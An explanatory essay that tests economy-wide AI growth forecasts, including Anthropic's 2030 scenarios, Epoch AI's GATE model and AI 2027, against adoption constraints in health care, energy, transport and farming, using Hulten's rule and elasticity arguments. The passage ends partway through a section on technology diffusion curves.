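# Checking economy-wide AI forecasts against the pace of adoption in health care, energy, transport and farming

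## What do whole-economy AI scenarios claim, and why check them sector by sector?

Since 2023, economists at banks, universities, international organisations and AI companies have published forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect total output, wages and jobs. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen. The lowest is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to growth over a decade. The highest comes from a computer model in which AI adds 30 points. Acemoglu's estimate implies an economy less than 1 percent larger after ten years than it would have been without AI. An economy that grew by 30 percent a year would be almost fourteen times its starting size after ten years.

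A whole-economy scenario projects a path for total output, wages or jobs under stated assumptions about AI. Most treat the economy as one block, but Cunningham's list includes models from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the Bank for International Settlements in which several industries buy from one another. Checking a scenario by sector means working out what it requires of hospitals, power companies, hauliers or farms, then judging whether each could deliver that in time.

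In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter urging policymakers to prioritise research on AI's economic effects, ahead of a transformation they called "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Acemoglu signed it even though he expects little from AI this decade.

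### The basic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, a little over $30 trillion in the United States. Economic growth is the yearly percentage change in GDP, adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with the combined quantity of labour and capital (machines, buildings and software). A country can raise its GDP by adding workers and machines, but its TFP rises only when it produces more from a given amount of labour and capital.

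Most recent work on AI and growth breaks jobs down into tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses the example of a nurse whose tasks include drawing blood, charting vital signs, ordering supplies and drafting discharge instructions. AI augments her work if it helps her draft the instructions faster, and automates part of it if it orders the supplies by itself. AI cannot bathe a patient, so that task does not change.

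Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users and uses after its invention. It is easy to confuse with capability. A system that can review contracts does not raise a law firm's contribution to GDP if the firm has not bought it, or has bought it but still has a lawyer read every page at the old speed.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed recent scenarios come from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out three paths for the United States up to 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme. They assume that GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

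| Scenario | GDP in 2030 against a path without AI | GDP in 2030 (2025 prices) | Share of income going to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | $34.1 trillion | 59% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | $36.3 trillion | 56% |
| Extreme | +32% | $44.4 trillion | 45% |

These percentages measure how much larger the economy is in 2030, not how fast it is growing by then. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year, which would double output in about five years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent growth. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the extreme one adds roughly $11 trillion of extra annual output in about three years.

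The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much each use saves and how often it replaces the worker outright. In the modest scenario, people use AI for 4 percent of the economy's tasks in 2030, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most of that work without it. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Anthropic says this would probably require both AI systems that improve themselves and fast adoption.

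Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and when they put the median answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario. Some of the economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should reveal how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

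The model divides the economy into two groups of occupations and has no industries, which is what matters most for a sector check. AI affects the cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and does not directly affect the others. A billing clerk in a hospital and one in a software company belong to the same group, although their employers work under very different rules. Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

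### GATE: growth as a feedback loop

The 30-point figure at the top of Cunningham's list comes from GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The research group Epoch AI built GATE and describes its core as a loop. Investment pays for more computation to train and run AI. With more computation, AI can take over more of the tasks people now do. This raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

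Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, build the loop from three modules. The first turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", meaning raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns effective compute into labour. Larger training runs raise the fraction of tasks that AI can do, and computing power left over for running the trained systems sets how many "digital workers" are available for each of those tasks. The third module turns labour into output:

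$$Y = A\,T^{\,1-\alpha-\mu}\,K^{\alpha}\,F^{\mu}, \qquad T = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \quad \rho<0$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $K$ is physical capital, $F$ is land and natural resources in fixed supply, and $A$ is a constant level of technology. $T$ is all the work done in the economy, added up over tasks numbered from 0 to 1. Only people can do the tasks that AI has not yet reached, while both people and AI systems can do the rest. Because $\rho$ is below zero, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that only people can do limit the total. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\mu$ set how strongly output depends on capital and land.

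The loop can run fast because it removes an old limit on growth. A country can usually build machines much faster than it can add workers, but in GATE it can also build AI that does the work of people.

GATE's equations contain one output, one stock of physical capital and one line of tasks that differ only in complexity. A task at a given point on that line could be driving a lorry or reading a scan. In the model, AI can do the task once training runs are large enough, without needing a licence or waiting for old lorries to wear out. GATE does make it more expensive to build capital quickly, but it applies that cost to the economy's physical capital as a whole, without distinguishing a power line from an office printer.

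In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. They then added frictions: companies that underinvest in research, investors who doubt full automation is possible, and workers who can never move to another task. Growth still reached 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated. They take this as evidence that bottlenecks matter less than sceptics think.

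That conclusion applies only to the bottlenecks they tried. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that critics have faulted GATE for not explicitly modelling diffusion or the robotics that manual work would need. The GATE paper lists other omissions, including scarce data, the difference between manual and cognitive tasks, and regulations that could keep AI out of certain occupations. The simulations also don't match actual investment. GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho are not certain why the gap is so large, but their possible explanations include future regulatory barriers and uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work. Epoch AI itself warns that GATE's outputs depend on the model's assumptions and are not the group's own forecasts.

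### AI 2027: growth as a result of automated research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story rather than a model. In it, a fictional company uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research, which leads by the end of 2027 to AI far better than any person at every cognitive task. The authors added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Korinek and colleagues come to nearly the opposite view of research. Even in their extreme scenario, faster discovery adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks still limit the pace of research. They say that their model leaves out some of the feedback from research to automation, and that their figure is probably a lower bound.

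The economic claims come late in the scenario. In the branch where the race between companies and countries continues, GDP is "ballooning" by the end of 2027. During 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI does the planning and governments waive the usual rules. Existing factories switch to making robots, which help build better factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy speeds up its growth. The authors reason from the conversion of car plants to aircraft production in the Second World War, and from their estimate that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

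One sector does lag in this story. New medicines arrive weekly but pass through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, at a pace the story describes as unprecedented and "still excruciatingly slow". The story therefore accounts for sector constraints, keeping one in place for medicines and having governments lift the others for factories.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck. Some, such as a shortage of computing power, slow AI progress itself. Others, such as the time it takes to build a factory or change a regulation, slow automation. Alexander writes that the scenario disputes the first kind.

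The same group, AI Futures Project, has since written a sequel, *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. Growth still reaches about 85 percent by 2032 or 2033, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

### Where forecasters actually disagree

A large survey suggests that people who expect 2 percent growth and people who expect 20 disagree about more than how good AI will get. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year. Economists gave, on average, a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses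 people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. Assuming that scenario, they forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year.

That figure is an average running to 2050, while GATE's are for world output at a given moment, so the comparison is rough. Still, the economists assume more capable AI than GATE requires for 12 percent growth, yet they expect less than a third of that growth. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. We can't tell from a survey which experts are right, but the results suggest that much of the argument is over how capability turns into output, which happens in particular industries.

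### Where the sector check came from

The case for looking at industries one at a time dates from the first months after ChatGPT. In January 2023 the policy researcher Eli Dourado asked in *Heretical thoughts on AI* whether AI might change everything except the economy. His precedent was computing, which the economist Robert Solow said in 1987 was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Dourado thought this still held after the internet and the smartphone. He proposed stating what AI would do to each large sector and then adding up the effects.

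Dourado began with housing, where local land-use rules drive costs in big cities and even the internet had not dislodged estate agents' commissions of nearly 6 percent. In energy, the obstacle was deployment, because building a solar farm, pipeline or transmission line meant years of permits, opposition and lawsuits. Rules on train crews and a ban on supersonic flight over land held back American transport. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what Dourado called industry dysfunction. Media was the only industry AI seemed sure to upend, and it makes up perhaps 2 percent of world GDP.

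This argument is an analogy. There is evidence that computers left certain bottlenecks in place, but only an assumption that AI will do the same. Dourado saw the risk, and recalled watching a jerky video clip over dial-up in the late 1990s and concluding that online video would never work. That forecast was wrong about the technology, though Dourado adds that it would have been right to forecast no meaningful contribution to growth.

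Later in 2023 Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, gathered the sceptical arguments in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. They start from a historical fact: trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never gone above 3 percent a year. Their central argument is that the weakest sector limits the whole. Imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings, and suppose AI makes writing a hundred times faster. The economy might only double. The arithmetic is easy to follow if half the workers write, half build, and people want essays and buildings in fixed proportion. Almost every writer can then become a builder, but that only doubles the number of builders, and there the gains stop. (Growth theorists have since turned this into formal models of "weak links".)

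Ramani and Wang add that societies often decline to use technology they already have. For example, London still employed well-paid Underground drivers decades after trains could run partly or fully automatically. They note that housing, energy, transport and health care make up over a third of US GDP. They do not rule out faster growth.

The technical half of their essay has held up less well than the economic half. They cited an analysis that called another tenfold increase in computing power impractical because it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Within two years, the Stargate commitment alone was $500 billion. But their economic argument, about permits, trials and train crews, did not depend on AI stalling, so AI's progress since then does not refute it.

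### Four constraints

Dourado's examples, and the omissions that GATE's builders list, come down largely to four things.

**Regulation** covers the licences, safety approvals, liability rules and planning laws that decide whether anyone may use a technology, and where. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, whom Cunningham quotes, calculated that national and EU rules could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30 percent. They assumed that regulation halves AI's reach in the work it affects, so their estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

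**Capital stock turnover** is the rate at which owners retire and replace existing equipment, vehicles and buildings. If a type of machine lasts twenty years and owners replace each one only when it wears out, they replace about 5 percent of the stock each year. Four years after a better version appears, it makes up about a fifth of the machines in use. Owners can adopt it faster by scrapping machines that still work, but this costs them money. Turnover hardly limits adoption where new software runs on the old machines.

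**Access to data** matters because AI systems learn from records of the work they are to do. Privacy law or commercial secrecy keeps some records from being combined, and other records have never been made. The GATE paper points out that data are especially costly for tasks that depend on physical work or experiment, and Ramani and Wang observe that experts often know answers they never bothered to write down.

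**Labour** can slow change when a sector lacks people to install and maintain new systems, or when workers and their unions resist them. It can also slow change because workers displaced by AI must find other jobs and, as Korinek and colleagues put it, a software engineer may find it difficult to become an electrician. But a shortage of workers can also push an employer to automate sooner.

The total delay depends on whether these constraints overlap or follow one another. A power company that must get a permit before it orders equipment waits for one and then the other, whereas a hospital that can train its staff while it waits for a regulator is delayed only by the longer of the two.

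### What a sector check can and cannot show

Checking a scenario sector by sector reveals its unstated requirements. The extreme scenario for 2030 includes a 32 percent gain. If the sectors Ramani and Wang name, which make up a third of GDP, gain nothing from AI by then, the rest of the economy, including banks, shops, software and manufacturing, would have to be about 48 percent larger than it would have been without AI, leaving aside changes in prices. That is much more than the headline figure suggests, and readers can compare the required gain with those industries' past growth.

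In the extreme scenario, pay outside the cognitive occupations rises 34 percent above what it would be without AI, because demand shifts towards work that AI does not do. Anthropic gives the example of construction, where AI speeds up design and permitting, more projects go ahead, and builders' wages rise. This assumes that paperwork is what holds projects up. If Dourado is right that lawsuits and local opposition cause the delay, faster paperwork would not bring many more projects. Records of past energy and building projects can help show which account is closer to the truth.

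Sector-by-sector evidence cannot show that AI will stop improving. Past adoption rates reflect weaker systems, and a drug trial or grid connection that took ten years under old rules may take two under new ones. In *AI 2027*, governments waive the rules and factories convert as they would for a war. A sector check can show which rules governments would have to waive and how long comparable conversions took, but it has no bearing on whether the AI that is supposed to plan the conversions will exist.

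## How is an economy-wide forecast turned into claims about sectors?

Whether slow progress in hospitals or power companies would spoil a forecast depends on how much of the forecast rests on them. Economists usually calculate this with a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. The result is accurate for small changes but becomes less accurate as changes grow, and scenarios of very fast growth are well within the range where it needs correcting.

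### The first-order rule

Suppose a country spends $100, of which $2 goes on medical billing, and AI cuts the cost of billing by a quarter. The country can now buy everything it bought before for $99.50. Its productivity has risen by about half a percent, which is billing's share of spending (2 percent) times the cost saving (25 percent). With savings in many places at once, the gains add up:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i \omega_i\, a_i$$

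Here $\omega_i$ is the share of spending on item $i$ and $a_i$ is the fall in its unit cost, in logarithms. Hulten's theorem is that only these two quantities matter when the savings are small and prices reflect costs. It makes no difference which firms buy from which, or how readily people swap one good for another. Before the change, a dollar spent on one thing was worth about as much to buyers as a dollar spent on anything else, since they would otherwise have moved it. So it hardly matters where they spend the 50 cents they save.

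The condition about prices is a weakness in health care and electricity, where governments and insurers set many prices, so spending there is only a rough guide to value.

Korinek and colleagues apply the rule to tasks. They assume that workers receive 60 percent of national income and that AI saves money only on work people now do, so the formula becomes:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

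The affected share, $m$, is the share of all work, weighted by pay, that AI can affect. The diffusion share, $d$, is the share of that work that people do with AI. If AI can help review contracts but lawyers use it on four contracts in ten, $d$ for contract review is 0.4. The gain per use, $a$, is the fall in unit cost when AI is used. A gain of 0.45 in logarithms means that the cost falls by 36 percent, and a gain of 0.80 means 55 percent.

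For the substantial scenario, the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. For the extreme scenario, it is 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or about 14 percent.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share, m | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion share, d | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per use, a | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
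| Share of all work done with AI, m × d | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| TFP gain by the first-order rule (log) | 0.003–0.004 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.144 |
| TFP gain in the full model | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Extra capital | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Extra GDP | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The starting values come from measurements of AI use, including a Census Bureau survey of firms, while the values for 2030 are assumptions. The range for $m$ follows researchers' ratings of which tasks AI could do. The starting gains come from field trials and leading firms. They are about a quarter of the 1.6 that Anthropic's researchers estimated from conversations with Claude, and the extreme scenario's 0.80 is half of it.

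Because the inputs multiply, moderate differences in each produce a large difference in the result. No input in the extreme scenario is more than 1.8 times its value in the substantial one, yet the TFP gain is about 4.5 times as large. For the same reason, a sector with capable AI and large savings contributes almost nothing if hardly anyone there uses the AI. The share of work done with AI has to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario's 30 percent.

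### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32 percent and TFP by only 13. Most of the difference comes from extra capital, which adds more to GDP than TFP does, although unemployment takes away some of the gain. When AI takes over a task outright, firms need more machines to do the work people used to do. Higher productivity also raises the return on investment, which encourages more investment. In the substantial scenario, TFP supplies roughly 3 points of the 8-point gain in GDP, and capital supplies about 5.

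The GDP figures depend on how readily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what owners can charge for its use. They concede that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a smaller increase, but argue that the capital is mostly computing equipment, which investors finance in a world market and can build in a year or two. Extra GDP in the extreme scenario falls from 32 percent to 21 percent if the capital stock grows by 1 percent instead of 3, and rises to 43 percent if capital is unlimited at an unchanged return.

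That matters especially for energy, because the model has only one kind of capital and doesn't distinguish a server from the substation that feeds it. If data centres wait years for a grid connection, the lower figure is the better guide, and the extreme scenario loses about a third of its gain even if every office adopts AI on schedule.

### How the same rule gives Acemoglu's low number

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses this rule to reach the lowest forecast on Cunningham's list. He takes about a fifth of work as exposed to AI and expects firms to find AI worth using for 23 percent of that work within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. He puts the average saving in labour costs at 27 percent, and labour makes up a little over half of the relevant costs. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.27 and by about 0.55 gives 0.007, or 0.7 percent over the decade.

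In the notation above, these inputs are $m = 0.20$, $d = 0.23$ and $a \approx 0.31$, nearly the same as the modest scenario's 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. Acemoglu's forecast is therefore close to the modest scenario spread over ten years instead of about five.

The inputs are open to dispute even among people who accept the rule. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones also worked on the 2030 scenarios.)

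Another objection is that the rule, as Acemoglu applies it, counts only the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for claiming to cover AI's whole economic effect while leaving out its most important channels. Its main example is research, where it argues that wider use of computation-heavy methods could double the rate of productivity growth. The objection is fair for a forecast covering several decades, but it matters less for 2030 if Korinek and colleagues are right that faster discovery takes decades to show up in output.

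### The rule with sectors in it

Nothing in the rule requires a single $m$, $d$ and $a$ for the whole economy. With a separate set for each sector $j$, it reads:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_j w_j\, m_j\, d_j\, a_j$$

The weight $w_j$ is the sector's total pay as a share of GDP, and the weights add up to 0.6. A sector check needs this form because it breaks one claim about the economy into three claims about each sector: how much of its work AI can affect, how much of that work people will do with AI, and how much they save by using it.

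Averaging $d$ and $a$ separately can also overstate their combined effect. Suppose half the affected work is in offices, where people use AI on 90 percent of it ($d$ = 0.9) and save 0.2 each time ($a$ = 0.2). The other half is in clinics, where people use AI on 10 percent of it and save 1.0 each time. The correct average of $d \times a$ is 0.14, but multiplying the separate averages gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, more than double. Korinek and colleagues avoid this error by averaging $a$ only over work that people do with AI. Taking $d$ from a general survey and $a$ from the most impressive trials does not avoid it.

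The weights come from the national accounts. A sector's value added is what it sells minus what it buys from other sectors, so the figures for all sectors add up to GDP. In its table *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024), the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that compiles the accounts, put farming, forestry and fishing at 1.0 percent of GDP in 2023 and mining at 1.5 percent, including 0.9 points from oil and gas wells. Utilities were at 1.5 percent in late 2025 and have stayed between 1.5 and 1.9 percent since 2005, according to the bureau's *Value Added by Industry* (2026). For health care and social assistance, which includes child care, the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* series (2026) gives an annual rate of $2.39 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or about 7.7 percent of GDP.

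| Sector | Share of GDP by value added |
|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 7.7% |
| Energy (utilities, and mining including oil and gas) | 3.0% |
| Transport and warehousing | a little over 3% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 1.0% |
| All four | about 15% |

This figure is less than half the "over a third" that Ramani and Wang gave for their own list, which included housing but not farming. It also leaves out some work that in practice belongs with these sectors. For instance, when a supermarket runs its own lorries, the drivers' work counts as retail rather than transport.

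If AI achieves nothing in these four sectors by 2030, and they hold about 15 percent of the economy's affected work, the extreme scenario's first-order gain falls from 0.144 to 0.122. (The true loss is probably somewhat larger, because hospitals spend heavily on staff.) The rest of the economy could offset that drop by using AI on 71 percent of affected work instead of 60 percent. By this arithmetic, complete failure in the four sectors would weaken the extreme scenario without refuting it.

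### Value added and spending

Americans spend about 18 percent of GDP on health, more than twice the health care sector's value added. The larger figure includes drugs and scanners, which count as manufacturing in the national accounts, and insurers' overheads, which count as finance. It also includes the electricity, food and rented space that hospitals buy from other sectors, and the work of many government hospitals.

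Which figure to use depends on the claim. If AI makes drug manufacture and insurance paperwork cheaper and only the work inside hospitals and clinics stays as it was, value added is the right measure of what has not changed. If drug approvals and insurance claims also stay as they were, spending is closer to the right measure. Using the spending figure for health, and keeping the other sectors' figures unchanged, raises the combined share of the four from about 15 percent to about 25 percent.

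In Hulten's original version, an industry's weight is its total sales divided by GDP, known as its Domar weight. These weights add up to more than 1 because a haulier's sales include the price of diesel, which is also counted in the fuel supplier's sales. The weights are correct as long as savings are also measured as a percentage of total sales. An analyst who measures savings as a percentage of value added but weights them by sales counts the diesel twice.

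### The work that the 2030 scenarios leave out

The weights above cover all the work in a sector, but Korinek and colleagues let AI directly affect only the cognitive occupations. These are twelve of the government's 22 major occupational groups and employ 62.4 percent of workers, including doctors, nurses and medical technicians. The ten groups left out include health care assistants, farm workers, builders, repairers, factory workers and drivers. (Power-plant operators officially count as production workers, so they too are outside, although engineers at the same company are inside.)

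Slow progress in robotics therefore cannot refute the extreme scenario. None of the scenario's inputs would change if driverless lorries stayed in a few cities and fruit-picking machines kept bruising the fruit. If such machines did spread quickly, their effect would add to the 32 percent.

Slow adoption at desks and in clinics could refute the scenario. For AI to do 30 percent of all work, it would have to do 48 percent of cognitive work, and by 2030 it would have to be able to affect 80 percent of cognitive work. Hospitals where doctors must repeat an AI system's reading themselves before acting on it, and utilities where engineers must check every calculation by hand, are evidence against the scenario. But cognitive work in banks, shops, schools, government and software firms counts just as much per dollar of pay, and there is far more of it.

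In the scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent, and the people who lose those jobs look for work mainly in manual occupations. Korinek and colleagues assume that employers in those occupations advertise half of their unfilled need for workers every month in the extreme case, compared with a tenth in the modest case. Half is very fast hiring for construction or elderly care, and evidence on training times in those trades is directly relevant to this assumption.

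### When the slow sectors become essential

In the calculation so far, a sector that AI does not change adds nothing to the economy-wide gain. It can also reduce the gain from other sectors if they need what it produces.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and one good becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to another, people buy about 5 percent less of it relative to the other. Because the quantity falls by less than the price rises, they spend a larger share of their money on it. Whenever σ is below 1 and some goods get cheaper, the goods that don't take a growing share of spending, so further savings on the cheaper goods apply to a shrinking share.

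In an economy where slow sectors make up 15 percent of spending and σ is 0.5, their share rises to 26 percent if costs in all the other sectors fall by 75 percent, and to 64 percent if those costs fall by 99 percent.

This effect already appears on a small scale in the extreme scenario. The first-order rule gives a gain of 0.144, equivalent to 15.5 percent, while the full model gives 13.4 percent, even though it includes a small gain from faster research. In the substantial scenario, the two results are almost the same.

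Jones and Tonetti work out the extreme case, in which some tasks become infinitely productive and the rest do not change. Divide the economy into a fast part, $f$, and an unchanged part, $u$:

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = \alpha_u Y_u^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \alpha_f Y_f^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

When σ is below 1 the exponents are negative, so as $Y_f$ grows without limit its term shrinks to zero. Total output is then a fixed multiple of $Y_u$. The size of that multiple follows from the unchanged part's original share of spending, $s$, which in competitive markets equals $\alpha_u (Y_u/Y)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$. Dividing the new output by the old leaves:

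$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The four sectors' combined share, $s$, is 0.15, so output can rise to at most 6.7 times its starting level if σ is 0.5, and 2.3 times if σ is 0.3. These limits on the level of output would hold even if everything outside the four sectors cost nothing.

The formula holds the inputs of the unchanged sectors fixed. Hospitals, for example, have no more staff after the change than before, even though everyone who worked outside the four sectors is now free. If those people and their equipment could all move into the four sectors and be as productive as the people and equipment already there, output in those sectors would rise by a further factor of $1/s$, and so would the limit. Ramani and Wang's example includes such a move, since the writers became builders. In practice, nurses need years of training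 and farms need land, so the actual limit lies somewhere between these two cases.

| σ | Limit on output, inputs fixed | Years to reach it at 15% growth | Limit if all inputs can move | Years to reach it at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 times | 6 | 15 times | 19 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 times | 14 | 44 times | 27 |
| 0.75 | about 300 times | 41 | about 2,000 times | 54 |

If the four sectors' share is 25 percent, the fixed-input limits for the two lower values of σ fall to 1.8 and 4 times starting output. An economy growing by 15 percent a year would reach these limits in about four and ten years, respectively.

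An economy would slow down well before it reached a limit. The figures below therefore show how much the other 85 percent must grow to deliver a given total, again with the four sectors' output held fixed.

| Total output | Required output of the rest, σ = 0.5 | Required output of the rest, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 32% higher | 40% higher | 43% higher |
| Doubled | 2.4 times | 3.4 times |
| Four times | 8.5 times | impossible |

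If weak links did not matter, the first row would be 38 percent. Complementarity between sectors therefore adds only a few percentage points to what the rest of the economy must achieve over the period the 2030 scenarios cover. But it becomes the main problem for a forecast that growth of 15 or 20 percent a year will last through the 2030s, since the four sectors would then also have to change or absorb a very large number of workers.

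Jones and Tonetti's own examples give smaller gains because they leave more of the economy unchanged. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. If AI made half of all paid work infinitely productive, and that half accounts for a third of GDP, GDP would rise by 18 percent with σ at 0.3.

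That seems inconsistent with the extreme scenario, where GDP rises by 32 percent although AI does work worth only 18 percent of GDP and roughly halves its cost. Under the fixed-input formula, even infinite productivity on that work would raise GDP by just 22 percent at σ of 0.5. The results differ because Korinek and colleagues let the capital stock grow by more than half and move displaced workers into other jobs, while the formula allows neither. Most of the extreme scenario's gain therefore depends on building and rehiring that must happen within about three years.

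### Small sectors and large shocks

A sector's small share of GDP can also understate the harm done when its supply falls short. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) gives the example of oil. Steep rises in the price of oil came before almost every American recession, and they seem to have done much more harm than Hulten's rule would predict from the oil industry's size.

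In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) extended the theorem to such cases by tracking how each industry's share changes as the shock grows. This adjustment almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. They applied the same method to long-run growth and found that Baumol's cost disease, in which industries with slow productivity growth gradually take a larger share of spending, lowered total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

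The correction makes the loss from a shortfall larger and the gain from a surplus smaller. For example, if electricity has the 1.5 percent share for utilities and almost nothing can replace it, so that σ is 0.1, a 30 percent shortfall would reduce GDP by about 3.3 percent, six times what the first-order rule gives. A 30 percent surplus would add only about 0.15 percent, less than half of the first-order figure. These numbers are illustrative, and σ for electricity may well be higher over several years, as firms find ways to use less. They still show why energy deserves more attention than its share of GDP suggests, since the main threat it poses to an AI boom is a shortage as data centres expand, and the first-order rule understates the loss from a shortage.

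### What is known about σ

The results depend heavily on whether σ is nearer to 0.3 or 0.75, and there is little evidence to settle this. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that goes back to one estimate covering three broad groups of occupations. They note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

Jones and Tonetti argue for an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, drawing on a large literature about how easily firms substitute machines for workers. A pooled analysis of many such studies puts the elasticity between machines and workers at 0.3, while two recent papers put it at 0.5 to 0.7 and at 0.4 to 0.5. When labour becomes more expensive, firms can automate more tasks as well as change the mix of tasks, so this elasticity should be higher than the one between tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as upper bounds. Their reasoning is sound, but it is consistent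 with any lower number. Two months earlier, in their slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they had used 0.5. With that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy added 50 percent to GDP, compared with 18 percent at 0.3.

More direct evidence comes from the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even as the amount of computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other things, its share should have kept rising as it got cheaper. The long fall fits a σ below 1, but the rise in the 1990s fits less well, because computers were getting cheaper then too.

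None of these studies measures how easily people can replace one sector's output with another's, which is what a sector check most needs. How easily machines replace workers in a factory is a poor guide to whether cheap software can replace a visit to a doctor. Substitution is probably easier in some sectors than in others. A video call can replace some journeys, and a better diagnosis can prevent some hospital stays, so σ may be well above 0.5 for part of transport and health care. It is hard to see what could replace food or electricity.

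## How long did earlier technologies take to spread, and why?

In the 2030 scenarios, people do 10 percent of the affected work with AI in mid-2026 and 20, 40 or 60 percent of it at the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that earlier technologies usually spread much more slowly than AI chatbots have recently. But the speed of those earlier technologies varied widely. Iowa's farmers switched to a new kind of seed in about four years, while steam locomotives took more than fifty years to spread by a comparable amount. Understanding why the seed spread so much faster helps show which precedent fits AI.

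### The S-shaped curve

Use of a new technology tends to grow slowly, then fast, then slowly again once few non-users remain. Economists usually describe this with a logistic curve:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

$P$ is the share of users or uses the technology has reached at time $t$, and $K$ is the ceiling at which that share settles. $b$ is the speed of adoption, and $a$ sets the start date by moving the whole curve earlier or later. $P$ grows at the rate $bP(K-P)/K$, so growth is slow when $P$ is small, fastest at half the ceiling, and slow again near the top. Stokey (2021) argues that one reason for the slow start is that early users make adoption cheaper for later ones.

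The equation can be rearranged into a straight line:

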